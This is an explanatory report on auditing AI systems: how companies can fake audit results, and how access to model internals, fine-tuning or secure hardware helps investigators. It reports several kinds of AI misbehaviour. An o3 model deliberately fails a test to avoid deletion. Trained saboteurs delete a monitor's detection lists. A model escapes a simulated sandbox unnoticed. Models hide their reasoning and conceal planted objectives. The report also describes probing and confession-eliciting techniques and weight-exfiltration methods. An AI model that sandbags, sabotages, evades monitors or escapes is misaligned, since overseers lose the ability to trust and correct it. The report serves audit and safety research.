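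The inquiry also relied on data from the bank. Nothing in the report suggests that Goldman Sachs altered the data, but a company could hand over records chosen to look representative and make its decisions look fair. According to *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), statistical tests can miss careful manipulation of this kind, especially if the company knows which checks the regulator will run. The paper advises auditors not to let the company choose the sample, and to keep access to the full dataset where possible. It describes a larger sample as the most effective defence, and New York's sample was very large.

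### How a company can pass with false answers

Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt by withholding documents. A company can also mislead an auditor by changing its answers to the auditor's test questions, because it often knows who is asking.

According to internal Meta documents reported by Reuters (2025), Japanese regulators in 2024 were checking for scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram by searching Meta's public Ad Library. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most in such searches, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, the staff's searches were finding no such adverts for days at a time. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the adverts also disappeared from its platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted adverts, but the regulators were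 using their search results as a sample of all adverts on the platforms, and the sample was no longer representative.

Formal audits are even easier to anticipate, since regulators often have to announce them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform could switch to a more lenient model during the audit and switch back afterwards.

A company may be able to pass an audit without a second model, by changing a few of its answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how few in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. In a test with 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by half a point. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points and the real gap is 6, the company can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. This is easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applicants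 belong to a minority, one changed answer moves that group's rate by 2.5 points.

A company can also answer every question honestly and then replace the model with one that agrees with the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) proved in *Fairness Auditing* that, for two groups of equal size s, the company can then widen the gap in how the model treats them by at least (N − B)/s, where B is the number of cases the auditor checked and N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap.

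Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by selecting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 selected women, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 400 cases, it could still create a gap of 60 points. Few employers would want to do that, and the ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested could not deviate as far as the theory allows. But passing an audit is good evidence only about the version the auditor tested, so investigators need to know whether customers are still using that version.

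### Detecting a faked answer from inside the model

The second task in the study by Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access exposes false answers. In this task, a developer receives one input but reports the model's response to another. The researchers wanted the false response to look plausible, so they chose a substitute input that resembled the real one but drew the opposite answer from the model with about the same confidence.

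When the probe had only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so its activations probably retain more of it.

These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far too low to justify accusing a company of fraud. The average includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than chance even with full access. Results improved as the number of queries rose to about 100, then levelled off.

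The outcome also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers used a cruder method, substituting the nearest input that had the opposite answer, the raw score alone exposed the cheating almost perfectly because the model was barely confident about such inputs. A more careful developer might also invent activations. The researchers expect that to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this, because their false responses always contained genuine activations from another input.

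An auditor who sees only a model's "yes" cannot tell whether it is genuine or false, so the auditor needs either access to some of the model's internals or independent knowledge of what the answer should be. Classifiers with only five input numbers illustrate this problem, which applies to models of any size, but they cannot be used to work out which layer of a large language model a regulator should ask for.

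### Checks that work from outside

Auditors can get that knowledge by using the product as ordinary customers and recording its answers. They can then plant the same questions in the official test. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a company as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where the company changes m of its n answers, the auditor plants k check questions, and q is the probability that the company cannot recognise a check question as one. If the company changes two answers out of 400 and q is 0.8, five checks catch it only 2% of the time and 50 checks 18% of the time.

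Their main proposal would force a company that wants to deceive the auditor to falsify more answers. The company first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then looks up a secret selection of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which entries someone reads. Since the company does not know which cases the auditor will look up, it would have to falsify answers across the whole set.

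In a simulation using COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, the method raised the number of answers a company had to change to hide half of a racial gap from 39 to 156. It also raised the chance that 50 checks would catch the company from 68% to 90%. The method helped much less with a dataset of Twitter posts in which the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, raising the chance of detection from 1.5% to 2.8%.

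Covert tests, such as the one Global Witness ran on Facebook, avoid much of this difficulty, and EU market surveillance authorities can already carry them out. But these tests depend on posing as a customer, so they can't be used on a model that a company uses only internally.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can also establish facts about a model without revealing it. Godinot and colleagues describe a version that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use, which would also make it harder for a company to swap models after an audit. Such proofs need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware can also protect an audit if the auditor trusts the manufacturer.

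### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models that anyone can download. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One model instructed to deceive replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

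Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, made the largest difference. Probes with that layer and only 100 transcripts averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and log-probabilities but no hidden layer. Combining the hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

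The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access varied by model. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without access to a hidden layer scored higher than 100 transcripts with it (0.88 against 0.85). A regulator that based its access requirement on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

Running nearly 21,000 transcripts through the four models to extract the internal data took 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time, so a company could hardly refuse this kind of access on grounds of cost. Investigations of long agent transcripts, like the Hugging Face inquiry, can be far more expensive.

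The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. They scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, with log-probabilities and no hidden layers. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie.

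The probes had probably learned to recognise features of the training examples other than lying. An instruction to deceive may leave its own traces in a model's activations, and a probe could score well by detecting those. An auditor who suspects a model of deceiving people without being told to cannot rely on such traces. The auditor would also lack the large set of the model's replies, already sorted into lies and honest answers, that every probe in this study had. Auditing games, in which teams search for an objective that researchers have planted in a language model, come closer to the case of deception without instructions.

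## Access needed to detect deception and hidden objectives

A company can spoil an audit by changing its model's answers. A model could also change its own answers, without the company's knowledge, if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by O'Brien, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. According to a note hidden in the test, models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. An auditor who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

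Running more tests does not solve this problem. If a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the auditor will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. A larger sample will only make that 2% figure more precise.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The newer model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes some models trying to find the program that will score them by searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

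### Apollo's case for looking inside

In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues gave the first full argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research contributed to the paper and returned to the subject in May 2026 with evidence about evaluation awareness.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so the auditor needs to know whether recognition changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on this, also with o3. When researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers cannot run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

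Editing the text works only if the model has written down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model, and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. A newer technique, which translates activations into sentences, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it. These figures come from different methods, and nobody knows the true rate. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

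Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This goes somewhat further than the evidence. Removing the passages nearly doubled o3's rate of covert actions, but the rate was already 13.2% with them in place, so auditors could have found covert actions without removing them. Apollo also sells evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends. Its argument better supports the narrower claim that a low rate of misbehaviour in a black-box test is weak evidence of safety, and that an outsider without access to internals cannot tell how weak.

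### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many evaluators rely on a model's written reasoning, which is easier to read than its activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the ability to do so may be fragile and that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

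AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The researchers gave models maths problems without letting them write out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing could also plan a deception without leaving a written trace, although the maths test does not show that any model has done so.

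Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

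Raw reasoning therefore remains useful to an evaluator, but a transcript that contains no scheming is less reassuring than it used to be, because the model may have schemed without writing it down.

### The 2025 auditing game

An audit of a real model is hard to judge because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. In an auditing game, the organisers plant the problem themselves, so they can check whether the auditors found it.

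Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even when this made its answers worse for users. They then trained it to conceal this objective.

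Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, looked for meaningful patterns in the model's activations, and used prompts that got around its training to conceal the objective. One such prompt made the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and did not find the objective.

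One failure by one team is weak evidence that black-box access is inadequate. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show how much each helped. A company could provide the training data without sharing the weights.

Later in 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting activations and for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one case an agent examined the model's internals, hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this by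 testing it. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Investigators can detect some problems without looking inside a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

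The researcher classified all five correctly from the transcripts and the agent's reports. One saboteur, asked to repair a program that monitored for dangerous AI behaviour, got it running by deleting the lists of behaviour it was supposed to detect. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage and that the situation might be a test.

The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were among thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An evaluator who receives only a company's summaries, not the underlying transcripts, could miss similar evidence.

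The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything or to recognise tests, so this success suggests only that black-box access with raw reasoning can be enough to catch a model that misbehaves openly.

### The sandbagging games

AISI ran a harder game, in which the organisers tried to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were deliberately underperforming.

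Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar, a large model, imitated a much smaller one unless a secret password appeared at the start of its input. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool descriptions were indented with the usual four spaces instead of two. The other three models were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The third was a small model padded to look large.

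In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and study activations, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only one of the five fit for release.

The auditors did not trust their evidence against Cedar. They had trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish honest from deceptive statements, and these gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. Reading Cedar's transcripts had revealed nothing suspicious, because its mistakes were ordinary for a smaller model. The white-box lie detector therefore did better on Cedar than the black-box methods. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model, and on Oak they did not work even in hindsight. Goyal and colleagues' probes had a similar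 weakness, doing well on familiar lies but badly on new ones.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, and the auditors identified it. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model. However, they did not have time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and wrongly became less suspicious of it too. They finished with two correct out of five, still worse than chance. When Taylor and colleagues later did this training, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

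Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised a harmless model's score on a hard science test by 10 points. Evaluators may therefore be able to use fine-tuning to find out whether a model could help someone attack a network, but they may not learn whether the model was hiding that ability.

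Fine-tuning, the most useful method in this game, needs only grey-box access. Taylor and colleagues warn, though, that sandbagging may be easier to remove from a model with a planted password than from one that underperforms for reasons of its own. They also forbade the organisers to train models specifically to fool white-box detectors, so the game probably overstated how well the probes work.

### When seeing inside did not help

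Black-box tools performed best in the largest comparison so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

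With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from three black-box techniques, with a second AI model writing a varied set of prompts for each:

- letting the target continue a piece of raw text, with no chat format (58.0%)
- making it write the user's messages (53.2%)
- writing the first words of its answer for it (51.6%).

The same techniques without the second model's help did no better than chat.

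White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the target began confessing to faults it did not have and the agent investigated them.

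Access to internals clearly helped in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight when it could see which concepts were active inside the model. But two of the black-box techniques found it in 15. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped there, but making the model write users' messages exposed the favouritism in almost every run.

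Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools, got distracted by noisy ones or failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator than the small model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, might get more from the same access. The study also did not cover the situation in which Apollo expects black-box tests to fail, because none of the 14 behaviours depended on the target recognising an audit. The results still show that a right to see activations is of little use to a body without the tools and staff to interpret them.

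The term "black-box access" leaves unclear whether an evaluator can write the start of the model's answer or make it produce the user's messages. A person using an ordinary chat window can do neither, so an evaluator promised black-box access would need to ask for these abilities by name.

### Permissions to ask for by name

Several other permissions also fall between a chat window and full white-box access, and each answers a different question:

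- Unfiltered written reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a deliberate wrong answer from a mistake, provided that the model writes its intentions down.
- Versions without refusals show what a model can do when it does not decline. Otherwise, a refusal to discuss a dangerous subject can look like ignorance of it. Apollo also wants such versions in order to look for tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed.
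- Fine-tuning tests whether a poor score reflects a real limit, as it did with Cedar.
- Activations can reveal that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo wants evaluators to have them by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely writes about being in a test.
- Earlier training checkpoints let an evaluator see when a behaviour appeared, and whether it later disappeared or merely became harder to see.

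Apollo also asks that, when a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, outside evaluators be allowed to run their tests on the model in that state. The request is modest because evaluators would not need to know how the suppression works. Without this access, the company and the evaluator could run the same test and get different results.

### Problems that begin before the final version

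Evaluators usually test a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them from the developer.

On this account, a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant while watched, and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A finished model may meet both conditions when an earlier version met only one. For instance, a half-trained model might write openly that it is giving the answers its training rewards in order to protect its own goals. By the end of training, it may have stopped writing this, whether or not it still answers that way for the same reason.

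A developer can make warning signs disappear from a model's reasoning without meaning to. Suppose engineers notice alarming passages in the reasoning and train the model on more acceptable examples. Each correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to write harmless-looking text while its aims stayed the same. An evaluator who received only the finished model would have no sign that this had happened.

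Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection. In the first, evaluators test checkpoints, either directly or by sending tests for the company to run. In the second, they examine the training data, the tasks and the model's attempts at them, because a model that schemes in an artificial test is less worrying than one that earned rewards for scheming throughout its training. In the third, they review what the developer's engineers saw and what they changed in response. Evaluators could do much of this while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

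Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet found a scheming model outside an experiment. Apollo also intends to offer these inspections itself. But the argument for inspecting models during training does not depend on scheming being common, because a test at the end will miss any problem that is visible only earlier, however much access the testers have.

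Internal use creates a similar gap. The saboteur models trained by Treutlein and colleagues mainly damaged work that looked like Anthropic's own. On coding tasks from ordinary users, two of the three committed flagrant sabotage less than 1% of the time. To catch such a model reliably, an outside evaluator would need to know what the company's staff ask it to do, and preferably see records of that work. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers training and internal use, within the limits described earlier.

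### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues grouped these permissions into three levels to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires for outside evaluators.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusals, filters switched off | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Also full activations and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies |
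| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and how well they work | Also detailed methods behind the company's own tests | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

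The first level gives more access than its "black-box" label suggests. It would have been enough to catch the overt saboteurs, and its checkpoints would allow the first of Apollo's three inspections. The second level adds fine-tuning, the most effective method in the sandbagging game, and Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already provide it without much risk.

Activations are harder to assign to an access level. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of them as grey-box access but leave them out of the second level. An evaluator at that level therefore could not run the probes that pointed to Cedar, or look for unspoken evaluation awareness as Anthropic did. It makes little sense to reserve activations for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, because a model that is only slightly better may still recognise most tests. It would be better to decide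 access by the question under investigation. An evaluator measuring how well a model writes code may not need activations, but one asked to certify that a model does not deceive its developers probably does.

Searching the training data was important to success in the 2025 game, but investigators would get a breakdown of its contents only at the third level, and a breakdown wouldn't let them search the data. None of the levels includes the record of engineers' decisions that Apollo wants to review.

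Time limits may matter as much as permissions. AISI's auditors had 240 person-hours, about a week and a half for a team of four, and missed Oak because they ran out of time for a test that would probably have exposed it. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

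## How access can leak model weights and how to limit the risk

Fine-tuning and access to activations can both help investigators expose a deceptive model. Companies hesitate to grant either, partly because they fear that someone else will get the model or the knowledge needed to rebuild it. Depending on the kind of access, someone could copy the weights, build a good imitation of the model, learn trade secrets, or obtain the passwords and keys to the company's systems.

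### What a company can lose

Outsiders can leak a model's weights only if they have a copy or can get one out of the company's machines. Hurel and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model without properly restricting access, and the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Imitating a model requires only black-box access. A competitor asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Simple models are cheap to imitate. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under $300 each to copy commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Chat models are harder to imitate. *From Models to Services* (Zhou,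 Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study which found that imitations mostly picked up a model's style and little of its knowledge or ability. A model's raw written reasoning may give an imitator more to learn from, and evaluators often see it when customers do not. METR (2026) classes hidden reasoning as sensitive data, along with the outputs of unreleased models.

Outside-the-box access exposes trade secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how behind a model. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

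Almost any remote access can expose credentials, including the key that lets a customer's program send questions to a model. A thief gains whatever access the stolen credentials allow. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

Hurel and colleagues rated these risks in an "access–risk matrix", drawing on three workshops and consultations with experts. Part of it looks like this:

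| Type of access | Theft or imitation | Rebuilding from know-how | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
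| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix's ratings are indicative, and Google funded the work. The ratings show how much each type of access could help an attacker, not how often such attacks happen. The matrix also counts distillation as theft, which helps explain why access limited to asking the model questions is rated "medium". A company that treats that rating as a risk to its weights would overestimate the danger of black-box audits.

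Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to plant a hidden flaw or remove safety controls. The risk is lower if an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy on the company's machines and the company deletes that copy afterwards. Their matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators.

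### Recovering weights through an interface

Querying a model can be enough to recover some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they worked out only how many numbers enter that layer, and estimated that extracting the layer itself would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results.

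The last layer is exposed because its output is much larger than its input. It takes in perhaps a few thousand numbers and produces a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries. Because the scores all depend on those few thousand numbers, they follow a pattern, and someone who collects enough scores can reconstruct the layer, apart from some mathematical ambiguity.

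The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, so it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this layer and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. The 2025 review *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* ranks recovering a model's weights or design among the most technically difficult forms of extraction.

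The cheapest version of the attack combined log-probabilities with a setting that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Typical interfaces now return at most 20 probabilities for each word the model writes, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

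Showing only the most likely words hides less than it seems to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that, if an interface returns true log-probabilities, the remaining uncertainty is only as large as the total probability of the words left out. If the top 20 words account for 99% of the probability, all the others share 1%. However, knowing these probabilities at each word does not necessarily let someone reproduce the model's abilities.

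Auditors can work within the limit for many purposes. In a hiring test, for example, "yes" and "no" will nearly always be among the top 20 words. A company could also give an auditor more detailed log-probabilities than it gives customers, and cap the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 20 million queries to extract ada's last layer, whereas the hiring study by Gao and colleagues gave each model about 48,000 profiles. Such a cap would not protect a company that hands over complete sets of logits, as Charnock and colleagues propose at their highest level of access, because a few thousand sets could be enough to reveal the last layer.

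### How much data an audit lets out

Comparing a model's size with the amount of data an auditor receives helps show which kinds of access could leak the whole model. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, so a copy takes up 1 terabyte (TB). An auditor who receives 100 million tokens of text, at 4 bytes each, gets 0.4 gigabytes (GB), or 0.04% of that. Even if someone had hidden part of the model in every byte of the text, leaking all the weights would take 2,500 such audits.

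Activations take up far more space. If the model has 100 layers with 16,384 activations each, at 2 bytes apiece, a single token produces about 3.3 megabytes (MB). About 305,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels, would fill 1 TB. Most investigators would have no use for a stolen copy of the weights, but someone who had tampered with the software could send the weights in files labelled as activations. A limit on file size would not reveal this, because an honest audit would involve sending just as much data.

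It is safer to let less out. Goyal and colleagues used up to 3,000 transcripts to train their lie detectors. Suppose each transcript has 500 tokens:

| What leaves the company | Amount | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 4.9 TB | 490% |
| Activations from one layer | 49 GB | 5% |
| One 2-byte score per token | 3 MB | 0.0003% |

In that study, adding only the hidden layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit of deeper access, so an auditor might need only what the second row lists. If the detector runs on the company's machines, the auditor needs only the scores in the third row.

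A company's ordinary business sends out much more text than an audit does. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who controls a company's server and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of its answers to customers. At about 1 TB of traffic a day, a 1 TB model could be stolen in roughly a day. They propose having a trusted second server check whether the model would have chosen those words, which they estimate would lengthen the theft to more than 200 days.

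The check is difficult because two uncompromised servers sometimes produce different words due to tiny rounding differences. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) turned the earlier method into a simple alarm, which went off for nearly all harmless traffic and missed one type of attack completely. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. On four models, it detected that attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

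An intruder who knew the random numbers the server used to choose words was harder to catch. On one model, such an intruder went unnoticed through 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take around 260 trillion tokens to steal, but a 256-bit password would take only about 8,400. No company can close this channel completely, because its servers have to send answers. Even so, weight theft is a poor reason to refuse a black-box audit, because the auditor adds so little to the text the servers already send out.

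### On the company's premises

If auditors work at the company on its equipment, the weights never have to leave. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called this the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". It has since proved feasible. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and METR now has a team at Anthropic.

Working on site does much less to protect trade secrets. An embedded evaluator works near staff and their screens, and RAND warns that secrets can leak in moments. Companies respond with the limits on interviews and publication described earlier. Working on site also takes time and travel. For an equality body in Lisbon or Helsinki, a week in San Francisco is a serious expense, and it may have to repeat most of the work when the model changes.

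Investigators can also send code instead of people. The company runs the code with the real weights, and only the results leave. Running the code can be cheap, as it was for Goyal and colleagues, though it would cost more for larger models. Someone at the company must also read the code and make sure that the results cannot conceal anything else, and this review probably costs more than running the code.

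This arrangement would have suited the Canadian regulators. OpenAI refused them access to its systems, partly on security grounds, but it could have run their searches on its training data and returned only counts of, for example, medical records. However, OpenAI would have seen every search, and the regulators would have had to trust it to use the right data.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, can solve most of that problem. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program running inside. In an audit, once the company and the investigator had both approved the program, the company could load the weights and the investigator could load the tests. Neither would see what the other had loaded, and only the agreed results would leave the enclave.

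Enclaves no longer slow a model down much. Zhou and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Hopper chips the protected mode adds less than 7% to the running time of most language-model queries, and almost nothing for larger models. At 7%, the 2.4 hours of computing in the study by Goyal and colleagues would take ten minutes longer. Apple already uses attestation to protect users' data in its Private Cloud Compute service, so companies can run this kind of system at scale. An audit would also need both sides to agree on the program and what it may return.

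Enclaves have had their own security flaws. Attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside one from timing and other side effects, and both sides have to trust the chip's maker. A customer also cannot set up an enclave alone. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 ways of securing AI services and found that customers needed the provider's help to adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against the provider. A private evaluator therefore has to negotiate for an enclave, while the European Commission could perhaps require one under its power to demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model.

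### Cryptographic methods

Cryptography can in principle offer similar protection without trusted hardware. With secure multi-party computation, several computers jointly run a model on data that none of them can read. Zhou and colleagues report that one system needed about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, the discrimination test described earlier, which requires 3,140 one-word decisions to find a 5-point gap, would take about 11 days. It would take longer with long CVs or with the leading models, which are much larger.

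Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that an answer came from a particular model. Zhou and colleagues cite a system that takes less than 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights. Proving all 3,140 decisions one after another could take up to 33 days. Rinberg and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for everyday services, but a regulator could ask for them for a small random sample of decisions.

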